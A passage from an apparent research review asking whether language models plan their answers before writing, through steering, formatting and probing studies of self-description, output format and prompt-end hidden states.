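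The researchers gave each model one score per questionnaire, then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. The first component's correlation was above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, although these are meant to measure traits as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

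To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, rate the items on six properties. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. This interpretation is incomplete, because the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component.

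Another check supported this. When asked to answer as a typical human, models disagreed less on certain items, and a score that emphasised those items correlated strongly with the component (r = 0.864). But both measures use the same original answers, so the correlation isn't independent confirmation.

Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesize that post-training causes the pattern by teaching models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They note, as a difficulty for this hypothesis, that models from the same developer can score very differently. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models.

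"Latent" in the paper's title refers to a statistical pattern inferred from many scores, not to hidden states. The component describes how models differ from one another, so an item that every model answered identically would contribute nothing to it, however firmly each model held that answer. The study is evidence that models have general tendencies to claim or deny experience, even when they have no earlier answer to continue, but not that a model has organised several points in advance.

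### A fixed order without headings

None of the studies so far records the order in which a model makes its points. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, though its models introduced assigned characters rather than themselves. The researchers created 1,144 profiles from 26 attributes, such as age, country, job and hobbies, and had eight post-trained models write three introductions for each profile.

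Xiao and colleagues took the opening sentence of each of 500 introductions per model and replaced names and numbers with placeholders. After this, 13.6% of Qwen3-4B's introductions had the same opening skeleton. The highest share was 20.5%, for CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play. The introductions contained almost no Markdown headings (an average of 0.0 for every model), so headings can't explain the similarity.

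How much a model's openings vary is a poor guide to how much the rest of its introductions vary. Llama-3.1-8B's most common opening skeleton covered only 2.9% of its texts, but Xiao and colleagues describe the body of its introductions as a fixed sequence of eleven parts. The sequence starts with a greeting, a name and a family background, moves through work, hardships, hobbies and beliefs, and ends with a recap of who the character is. Qwen3-30B-A3B's openings were about as varied, but it rearranged or dropped parts to suit the character.

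Llama's introductions look like an answer template with very little surface format. However, Xiao and colleagues provide only an outline and some sample texts, and don't report how often the eleven parts came in that order. The prompt also suggested an order by asking for "who you are, your background, your values, what matters to you" and a view of the world. Qwen3-30B-A3B received the same request and departed from it, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell whether post-training created the pattern.

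### Steering a model while it describes itself

Several researchers have probed or steered the hidden states of open models as the models described themselves. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) examines a recurring disclaimer, that the model is only an AI or has no feelings, in eight base models and their post-trained versions. Each model answered ten prompts about itself ten times. A language model judged the answers, and its decisions on disclaimers matched a human's on all 87 samples checked.

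Disclaimers appeared in 12% of the base models' answers, 36% of the post-trained models' answers on plain text, and 53% of the same models' answers with the chat template. Claims of feeling or experience appeared in 5.5%, 15% and 1%, respectively. The chat template therefore has a considerable effect on what a model writes about its inner life, even though the template contains no information about that inner life.

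For three of the post-trained models, Maczan then computed a direction at the middle layer:

d = average hidden state when disclaiming − average hidden state when not disclaiming

Maczan added 2d to the state at every token the model generated, or subtracted it, and measured how many answers contained a disclaimer.

| Model | Chat template, no steering | Direction added | Direction subtracted | No chat template | No chat template, direction added |
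|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% | 28% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% | 33% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% | 52% | 75% |

Without the chat template, adding the direction raised the rate of disclaimers to at least the level seen with the template. As a control, Maczan used a random direction of the same size, which had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the real direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that result isn't convincing. The 30-point rise from adding the real direction is stronger evidence, because the random direction lowered the rate. Steering also works only within a narrow range of strengths. At a strength of 3 instead of 2, 15% of the answers were broken, and at 6 all of them were.

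Maczan also trained probes to detect disclaiming from the hidden state at a given token. They reached an average AUC of 0.82, meaning a randomly chosen disclaiming token scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 82% of the time. The probes used hidden states from the answer as the model wrote it, and the steering also acted on every generated token. Together the results are good evidence that an internal direction influences whether a disclaimer appears, but they don't show that the model had decided to include one by the end of the prompt.

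The disclaimer may be part of a broader assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states over the answers for each role. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the models' normal answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It closely matched the direction along which the roles differed most.

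Lu and colleagues then steered the models while asking questions such as "Who are you?". Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to fully adopt an assigned role and stop identifying as an AI. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The character represented along this axis therefore causally affects how the models describe themselves.

The components that distinguish the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chat answers, so they are very different from a stored outline. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns content and syntax, which are closer to what an answer template would specify.

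They also found that models tend to move away from the assistant end when users ask about the model's own workings or are emotionally vulnerable. Something similar might happen in the therapy sessions. Gradual drift could help explain why the themes became more common over a continuous conversation, but not why they appeared in the first answer.

Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many components that people can try to label. They told the model to focus on focus, then asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed features labelled as deception or role-play, and in 16% when they amplified them. They infer that the model might be role-playing when it denies being conscious, as it usually does. They concede that steering may have partly undone training to deny consciousness.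 The same steering produced no claims of experience after the control prompts, so the effect depends on both the instruction and the features.

*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports that adding an "introspection direction" increased introspective vocabulary, but that subtracting it made the text incoherent without removing the introspection. *Don't Ask* (2026), which examines models' numerical reports about their own states, tested its probes by steering ordinary replies along them. An external judge picked the reply steered toward the intended state in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state. Directions like these change the tone or vocabulary of a whole reply, and neither result concerns the order of its points.

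### Training text, assistant character and prompt

Models' descriptions of themselves probably draw heavily on text about AI and about people. Base models already produce some disclaimers. When Lu and colleagues fed the roleplay answers to the base version of Gemma, the roles differed along nearly the same lines as in the post-trained version, which suggests that pre-training creates most of these distinctions. Khadangi and colleagues point out that training data contain many therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, which give a model a pattern for describing developers as parents and corrections as punishment. Shared training data of this kind would help explain why models from rival companies describe themselves in similar ways.

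It doesn't explain why Claude declined to tell one. Post-training is a more likely reason for such differences, and Maczan's design allows a rough estimate of its effect on disclaimers. With plain-text input, post-training raised the disclaimer rate from 12% to 36%. Adding the chat template to the same post-trained models raised it by another 17 percentage points. So the trained-in character matters, but a good part of it appears only when the input looks like a chat.

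Cues in the prompt have the most direct support, because experimenters can change them and watch the answer change. Changing the therapist lowered the average anxiety score from 13.1 to almost zero, and the adjective prompt contained many of the adjectives. But the prompt alone can't explain why models respond differently to the same request. It seems most likely that the prompt selects among patterns learned in training, and that post-training makes some of them much easier to select.

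This explanation works with or without a latent template. A denial of feelings may follow from a stock opening such as "As a large language model", or the model may have represented the denial before it wrote the opening. A more informative version of Maczan's experiment would add the disclaimer direction only at the last token of the prompt, force a neutral opening sentence, and check whether the disclaimer still appears later.

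## What formatting changes and what survives it

If a model organises an answer before formatting it, someone who asks for plain paragraphs instead of bullets should get the same points in the same order, as in Replies A and B of the invented example. If the layout helps to produce the content, changing the layout should change the points. Most experiments on formatting don't compare whole outlines, so they test these predictions only in part. Researchers have removed the layout from finished answers, forbidden it in the prompt, asked for other formats, and induced formatting by altering hidden states.

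### Telling models apart without their layout

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each, keeping 1,000 for testing. The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time.

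They repeated the test with four smaller post-trained models and their base versions. Then they altered the texts in several ways to find out what the classifier relied on. The table gives its accuracy in each case.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat products | Four small post-trained models | Base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Layout only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
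| Words only, without punctuation or markup | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The layout-only texts kept the Markdown (the typed marks that chat programs display as formatting, such as headings, bullets and bold type) and replaced everything else with "xxx". This was enough to identify the product almost three times out of four. ChatGPT tended to put the key phrase of each numbered item in bold, while Claude often used no bold type or headings at all. Base models were much harder to tell apart by layout, probably because they mostly write plain text. But they were continuing web pages instead of answering chat requests, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

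Layout is distinctive, but the classifier was still 95.1% accurate using words alone. When Sun and colleagues told the four small models to write plain text with no lists or bold type, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

For the last three kinds of text, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers. A paraphrase changes much of the wording and a translation changes all of it, so a classifier that still succeeds must be using something else, such as which examples a model picks and how much detail it gives. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers differ in meaning as well as style. But the instructions to paraphrase or translate didn't ask for a new layout or order, so the rewritten texts could have kept both. The one-paragraph summary is a stricter test because it removes the lists and most of the detail. Accuracy on the summaries fell to 58.1%, still well above chance.

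The surviving signal does not show that a model plans its answer. The classifier still reached 88.9% after shuffling destroyed the order of an answer's points, so most of the signal lies in the choice of words and content. The classifier also learned from thousands of different prompts, which favours habits that a model shows everywhere over the organisation of any one answer. A template that all five products shared would not help it tell them apart. Because the rewriting starts from finished text, it can't show whether the model chose its content before writing the first word or while writing.

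Another of their experiments shows how easily such habits pass from one model to another. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart then fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Guessing would give 50%.

### Forbidding Markdown

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve post-trained models to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, though Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only three. Each model wrote every essay twice, once with no formatting instructions and once with an instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown, headings, bullets, bold type or lists. Freeburg counted the Markdown features and the em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of machine-written text. All figures are per 1,000 words.

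| Model | Markdown features, no instruction | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
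| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed all Markdown from eleven of the models' answers and left 0.9 Markdown features per 1,000 words in Claude Haiku 3.5's. Surface format is therefore easy to switch off. The instruction didn't mention em dashes, and its effect on them was less predictable. GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes, while the Claude models dropped nearly all of theirs.

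Freeburg then told four of the models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none. GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words, down from 11.51 with no instruction, and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57, down from 8.66. In eight published human-written essays, the rate averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so most of the models' rates are not unusual for human prose.

Freeburg's explanation for these measurements, "structural internalization", goes much further than the measurements themselves. Freeburg proposes that models trained on large amounts of Markdown absorb the habit of dividing text into units as well as the marks themselves. On this account, when a prompt forbids the marks, models keep dividing text with em dashes, which are also acceptable in prose, and post-training strengthens or weakens this tendency.

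Across the twelve models in Freeburg's figures, those that use more Markdown also tend to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57, which gives some support for a link between the two. But the Claude results don't fit well with the claim that em dashes survive because a ban on formatting doesn't cover them. The comparison with a base model is also weak evidence. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, far below the human average, and the post-trained version wrote none. The base version also used more Markdown, with 28 features against 5, so post-training seems to have reduced the markup in this pair.

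Freeburg acknowledges that the explanation is hard to refute, because it can account for both a high rate of em dashes (the tendency was amplified) and a low one (it was suppressed). The dashes may instead come from nineteenth-century books in the training data, or human raters may have preferred prose that sounded educated.

Even if the conjecture is right, a general tendency to divide text into units is not an answer template. Freeburg counted marks rather than the points each essay made, so the essays written under the ban may or may not have kept the outline of the formatted ones. The ban on training vocabulary in the therapy sessions left a similar question open, because removing the usual signs of something doesn't show what produced them.

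### The same question in chat, JSON and XML

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models the same questions, requested the answers in different formats, and compared their content. The 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", each had many acceptable answers, and each of the 44 models answered every prompt four times. The models replied with a single word in the chat condition, and in the others they put the word in a wrapper such as JSON, a notation with labelled fields that programs use to exchange data. Parikh asked for the format but did not enforce it.

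The main measure is how unusual a model's answer is among the answers of the other 43 models in the same format:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 2 bits if it makes up a quarter of the others' answers and 1 bit if it makes up half. The average fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON, roughly equivalent to an answer's share rising from 29% to 33%. For "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%.

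The most common answer across all the models stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. This suggests that the content survives the change of format and becomes more uniform, though the results for individual models are less stable. Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the most common one, and sampled each case 20 times in both formats. JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 76 of them, or 53%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. In 29% of the cases, the model switched to the most common answer.

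Some answers switched completely between chat and JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra named mango as a fruit in all 20 chat replies and apple in all 20 JSON replies. Claude Fable 5 still named mango in 19 of its 20 JSON replies, but when asked for a colour, it answered "cerulean" in every JSON reply and in no chat reply. Providers setting a lower temperature for JSON can't easily explain this, because repeated answers from the same model varied almost as much in JSON as in chat.

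The effect also depends on which format the prompt requests. XML, which marks fields with tags, lowered the average surprisal about as much as JSON. The data formats YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and plain square brackets raised the average by 0.13 bits. Parikh's explanation is that developers train models to call software tools using JSON and XML, and that this training favours conventional values. Forcing valid JSON during sampling reduced surprisal by only a further 0.03 bits, so most of the reduction seems to come from the request itself.

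These results count against the simplest version of the idea in this report's title, that a model chooses its content without regard to format and then wraps it, because GPT-5.6 Terra's choice of fruit depended on the wrapper. A model could still plan its content based on both the question and the requested format. It is also unclear when the format affected the choice. A model writes the opening of the JSON wrapper before the word, so either the instruction or those opening characters may have changed the choice.

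One-word answers have no order of points, so this experiment tests only the selection of content. Longer answers are harder to test because a request for JSON often lists the fields to fill in, which supplies the organisation. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) controls for this on maths problems by comparing four prompts. The first sets out a JSON structure with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, the steps with checks, and the final answer. The second sets out the same fields in XML. The third asks for the same things in ordinary prose with no required format, and the fourth only tells the model to think step by step. Comparing the JSON and detailed prose prompts shows the effect of the format, while comparing the two prose prompts shows the effect of the more detailed request.

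Researchers could use the same control to test for answer templates by applying it to a question that leaves the choice of points open, then comparing the outlines of the answers. *ReFormBench* (2026) includes labelling instructions that could help. They cover visible features such as lists, headings and tables, as well as organisation that only appears over the whole response, such as an overview followed by details, a comparison or a chronological order. The labeller must quote evidence for each feature and may not infer features from the topic. With labels like these, or with QUDsim, which matches the questions that two texts answer, researchers could check whether a model's prose and bulleted answers follow the same sequence.

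### With and without the chat template

Users don't see the chat template, but it is part of the format of every conversation. *The Price of Format* tests how much it narrows the answers of five small post-trained models. The paper mainly compares the full template with a plain prompt that contains only the instruction. The tasks include answering questions, completing stories, writing news, and recommending books and travel destinations.

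For questions and stories, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and measured diversity as the average embedding distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between them. For news, travel and books, they generated 1,024 responses, had GPT-4o label each one's topic, place or title, and computed the entropy of the labels. They sampled all responses at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

The plain prompt gave more varied responses in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. With Llama-3-8B, the average distance between completions of the same story doubled on one dataset, from 0.19 to 0.38, and the distance between answers to the same explanatory question rose from 0.14 to 0.21. For book recommendations, the entropy rose from 1.49 to 4.03. The paper's formula should give a value between 0 and 1, so these are presumably ordinary entropies. If they use natural logarithms, this is like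 going from about four equally common titles to about 56.

Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or reducing them to the words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety. A dialogue layout seems to trigger habits from post-training even without the exact tokens the models saw during that training.

Part of the extra variety may come from worse answers. In a version of Llama that the researchers trained, removing the chat template lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 39% to 24%. To separate the effect of the markers from that of an unfamiliar input, they trained another copy of the same base model on the same data without chat formatting. This copy gave more varied answers to questions than the copy trained and prompted with the chat template. But on two of the three story datasets, its increase in variety was less than a third of the increase from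 removing the template after training. Much of the difference for stories may therefore be due to the mismatch between training and use.

The researchers also found that responses to plain prompts varied more in length and number of sentences. They measured diversity only at the level of individual responses and left variation in discourse, the way a text develops, to future work. A set of stories can have different characters, settings and lengths and still follow the same outline. It therefore isn't known whether removing the chat template changes a model's answer templates or only what it puts in them.

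### How narrow are the choices?

*The Price of Format* also measured next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens of a response and found it lower with the chat template. Yang and colleagues use the branching factor, the exponential of the average next-token entropy, which expresses entropy as an effective number of options.

Suppose an answer has three tokens. The model chooses the first from four equally likely options, with an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386, and the second from two, with an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. The third is certain, so its entropy is 0. The average is 0.693, and the branching factor is

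B = exp(0.693) = 2

There are 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 possible answers, the same number as if the model had two options at every step (2³ = 8). The effective number of options is lower when they aren't equally likely. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which corresponds to 1.38 equally likely options.

This model has the same branching factor, 2, as one with two equally likely options at every step. But its whole answer is settled after two tokens, while the other model still has two options at the third. Yang and colleagues give a similar example to show what an average can hide. This is a serious limitation for studying answer templates, because the measure can't distinguish an answer that is fixed early from one that stays open until the end.

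Post-training lowers the branching factor by different amounts depending on the task and the settings. On science and maths exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the base version of Llama-3-70B already had a branching factor of only 1.31, so post-training had little room to lower it and brought it to 1.28.

Yang and colleagues used a story task to measure the branching factor after successive stages of post-training. In one set of models, most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training on preferences between answers lowered it to 2.17. In the OLMo-2 models, supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect at 7 billion parameters and preference training at 13 billion.

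Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that the branching factor can fall over the course of an answer without the model following a plan, though they remark that the fall would also fit with one. It occurs even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. When they replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in base and post-trained models alike. Each new word rules out some continuations, so text can become more predictable whether or not the model is following a plan.

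In another experiment offered as evidence that models commit to a path, researchers cut off a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and had the model write new endings. Accuracy dropped, and it dropped more when the cut came at the 200th token. But if the beginnings are typical and the sampling settings haven't changed, new endings sampled from the model should be right as often, on average, as the original ones. The drop must therefore come from a difference in how the researchers chose the beginnings or sampled the endings, and it doesn't show that the model was following a stored plan.

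The finding that an assistant-style opening narrows a base model's choices is more relevant, but it depends on where the opening came from. Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote the answers, but a smaller post-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a word whenever the base model gave its most likely next token a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer.

The smaller model had been trained to answer questions, so the words it supplied may have contributed the first step of the content as well as the style. A cleaner test would give the base model one fixed opening for every question, such as "Sure, here are the main points", and check whether it makes the same points as the post-trained model.

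### Steering the format

A prompt that asks for bullets changes the words the model reads, so a change in content might come from the wording of the request. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, avoided this by changing the format through the hidden states. They paired questions such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same questions plus a format instruction, and recorded the prompt-end state for each. They then averaged the differences:

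v = average of (state with instruction − state without instruction)

Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one of them, which leaves a direction for the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues scaled it to length 1, giving u, and added it to the state h at one layer while the model answered new questions:

new h = h + (z − h·u)u

Here z is the average value of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z is 10 and h·u is 4 for the current state, the method adds 6u to the state, which raises h·u to the value it would typically have if the user had asked for the format.

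Stolfo and colleagues tested instructions such as writing JSON, using only lowercase letters, highlighting text and answering in a given language. Without an instruction in the prompt, the four models met these requirements by accident about 10% of the time. Steering with a direction for the instruction raised the rate to about 30%. Models given the instruction in words complied 60% to 90% of the time, so the direction reproduces only part of the instruction's effect. When the researchers converted the directions into tokens, the JSON direction corresponded most strongly to brackets and the word "JSON", and the bullet-list direction to bullet characters and asterisks.

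In Phi-3, one of the models, the prompt-end state strongly reflected some instructions. In some layers, two prompts that asked different questions but both requested an answer in Urdu had more similar states than two prompts that asked the same question when only one requested Urdu. The instruction to put the answer in quotation marks had a weaker effect. So a model's state before the first word can contain a lot about the coming format, and adding that information to the model's state on other prompts can produce the format. But the researchers steered at every token, so the result doesn't show that the prompt-end state alone determines the layout.

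Stolfo and colleagues checked whether the content survives steering by having GPT-4o, without seeing the format instruction, write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether it described the political, social and economic climate. GPT-4o then judged each answer by these questions. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) also uses a language model to rate fidelity to the task separately from the quality of the text. Such checks can show that a steered answer still fulfils the task, but not that it makes the same points as the unsteered one, since two good essays on Van Buren might share few points and order them differently.

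If a stricter comparison found the same points in the same order after steering, it would show that the model can change its layout without changing its organisation. Format and content would then depend on at least partly separate information inside the model, as they must if the model holds a template for its answer before formatting it. But this result would not show that the model had chosen its points before it began to write, because a model that chose each point only on reaching it could also make the same choices with or without bullets.

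## Probing the internal state before the first word

If a model decides what points to make before it starts writing, its hidden states at the end of the prompt should contain some trace of them. Researchers have trained probes on those states to predict how long an answer will be, how many steps it will take, which animal it will mention and whether it will be correct. The probes mostly beat chance. It is harder to tell whether they detect a plan or just features of the prompt, because much about the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone.

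### Training a probe

The animal-story task that Dong and colleagues used makes a good example. The model reads the first sentence of a children's story and has to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. Training a probe to predict the animal takes six steps:

1. Collect many opening sentences and turn each one into a prompt.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the prompt-end state at every layer.
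3. Let the model write its sentence and record which animal appears.
4. Divide the examples into a training set (60%), a validation set for choosing settings (20%) and a test set (20%).
5. Adjust the probe's weights until its predictions on the training set are as close as possible to the recorded animals. The language model itself doesn't change.
6. Score the probe on the test set and compare it with a predictor that has no access to the hidden states.

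At the third step, Dong and colleagues kept only each model's four most common animals. They discarded sentences that mentioned no animal, several animals, or an animal in the first two words. The last exclusion keeps a probe from succeeding just by predicting the next word.

Their probe is slightly more flexible than the simplest kind:

prediction = g(W₂ · max(0, W₁·h + b₁) + b₂)

The inner part computes a set of intermediate values from the hidden state h and replaces the negative ones with zero, so the probe can detect patterns that a single weighted sum would miss. Dong and colleagues tried between 1 and 1,024 intermediate values. Performance levelled off at around 8 to 32 values, depending on the property, so the probes didn't need much capacity.

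### Six properties of an unwritten answer

Dong and colleagues tested six properties, using two datasets for each.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to eight |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
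| Multiple-choice answer | Explain in one sentence, then choose | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice was correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | Whether the verdict matched the truth |

The main tests covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base and a post-trained version. All used greedy decoding, equivalent to temperature zero, so each model gave exactly one answer to each prompt. Dong and colleagues suggest that for sampled answers, a probe could predict an average or a distribution over several draws, but they leave this to future work.

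The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the true ones for the post-trained models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat chance for both kinds of model. Chance was 25% for the animals, 20% for the multiple-choice options and 50% for the last two properties, because the researchers balanced the classes.

Dong and colleagues infer that models learn to plan content during pre-training but need further training to plan structure. But the two kinds of model received different prompts. The base models first saw several worked examples, which in the story task included tagged animals such as an owl and a rabbit. These examples may account for some of the difference.

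The properties were easiest to read at different depths. Length and step count were easiest to read in the middle layers and became somewhat harder to read towards the end, while the animal and the chosen option became readable in the later layers. Whether the answer would be correct was about equally readable in all but the first few layers. In tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models gave better predictions than smaller ones of the same family, but size didn't predict the results across families.

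The probes also transferred between datasets for the same task, for example from school maths to harder competition problems. Their length and step predictions became less accurate but still correlated strongly with the actual values, and the other predictions stayed above chance. So the probes hadn't simply memorised the quirks of one dataset, but they could still have relied on patterns in the wording of prompts that both datasets share. For example, if stories set by a pond tend to include a duck in one collection, they probably do in the other too.

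In another test, Dong and colleagues probed the model at successive points in the answer before the animal's name. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then focuses on local word choice, and that by the end the preceding text makes the outcome clear.

The training data suggests a more ordinary explanation. It included states from the end of the prompt and from answers cut off several tokens before the key word. If most of these cuts fell close to the key word, the probes had few training examples from the middle of answers and would do worse there whatever the model represented.

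The test sets apparently included shortened answers too, so the main scores don't describe prompt-end states alone. This could be an especially serious problem for length. If the label for a shortened answer is the number of tokens left, an answer cut near its end has a very small label. A probe could easily tell such an answer from one the model hasn't started, which would raise the correlation.

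Dong and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so they don't test whether the prompt's wording alone is enough to predict the response. They compare the classification probes with chance, and the length probe with the models' own estimates of their answer length, which were much less accurate. One of their multiple-choice questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include a grocery cart. Anyone who understood the question could predict the model's choice without knowing anything about the model.

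### What the prompt's words give away

A prompt-end state h is a fixed function of the prompt x, so it can't contain more information than the prompt does about the answer y:

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect predictor given only the prompt would therefore match or beat any probe. A probe can beat a text-only baseline only because the model has already processed the prompt in a way that makes a property easier to extract. The measured advantage depends on how well the baseline predicts that property from the text.

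Merzouk and colleagues probed for answer length. Their main experiments used three post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. They joined the states from all layers into one list and trained a linear probe on it. Unlike Dong and colleagues, they sampled the answers, using a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the probe's average error for Llama on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

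| Predictor | Average error in tokens | Improvement on the constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (the median length) | 58.7 | – |
| Prompt length and word frequencies | 50.5 | 8.2 |
| Probe on the prompt-end state | 42.3 | 16.4 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 | 23.9 |

The text-only predictor achieves half of the probe's improvement (8.2 of 16.4 tokens). Variation between resampled answers limits the possible improvement (last row). The text-only predictor achieves 34% of that, and the probe achieves 69%.

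The other half is weaker evidence of the model's own computation than it looks, because this text-only predictor is crude. It uses the prompt's length and the frequencies of up to 5,000 terms but ignores word order, so it has too little information to determine how many calculations a problem needs.

The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that Merzouk and colleagues tested. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's error. In a single test of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, it was 71% on GSM8K, almost the same as Llama's 72%. Merzouk and colleagues ran the text-only predictor only for Llama on GSM8K, so nobody knows how much of the improvement on the other datasets comes from the wording.

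The counting tasks show that a good probe score can be misleading. When the prompt asked Llama to count down from a given number to zero, the probe's average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the constant guess. But the prompt states the number that determines the answer's length, so a probe can succeed by reading off that number.

*LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, raises a similar difficulty. It probes the state at the first generated token and treats a high correlation with the final length as a sign that the model has formed a global strategy. But if the user asked for a particular length, the state may simply contain that request.

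### An estimate that changes during the answer

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict, at every token of the answer, how many tokens were left. They compared its predictions with a countdown that starts from the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. If the model fixed the length in advance and the first estimate was accurate, the probe's later predictions would be little better than the countdown.

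On GSM8K, the countdown for Llama was off by 44.0 tokens on average and the fresh readings by 36.6. The fresh readings were better by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations, about equal in two and worse in five. So in most cases, later states contain information about length that the first estimate missed. Some of that information must reflect random choices the model made as it wrote.

It might also come from the words already written. A phrase such as "so the total is" suggests that a maths answer is nearly over, and *LARFT* reports that the length of the text so far can be read from the second layer onwards. Merzouk and colleagues didn't compare their second probe with a predictor that reads the unfinished answer, so we don't know how much these cues contribute.

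Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they reconsider something, and Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times in 1,287 answers to GSM8K problems. At those points, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable positions in other answers it fell by 0.7. In one example the prediction rose from 71 to 277, although the true remaining length was about 800.

This could mean that the model represents the extra work ahead, or just that the probe learned to associate "Wait" with long continuations. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it matched positions but not words. Either way, the estimate changes with what the model has just written, so it isn't simply carried over from the prompt.

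A probe that has found a general representation of length should also work on new kinds of questions. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by training the second probe on one dataset and applying it to another. The baseline to beat was a constant guess fitted to the new dataset.

| Training data | Test data | Beat the constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language questions | Other natural-language questions | 19 of 26 |
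| Natural-language questions | Counting tasks | 10 of 18 |
| Counting tasks | Natural-language questions | 0 of 22 |
| Counting tasks | The other counting task | 2 of 6 |

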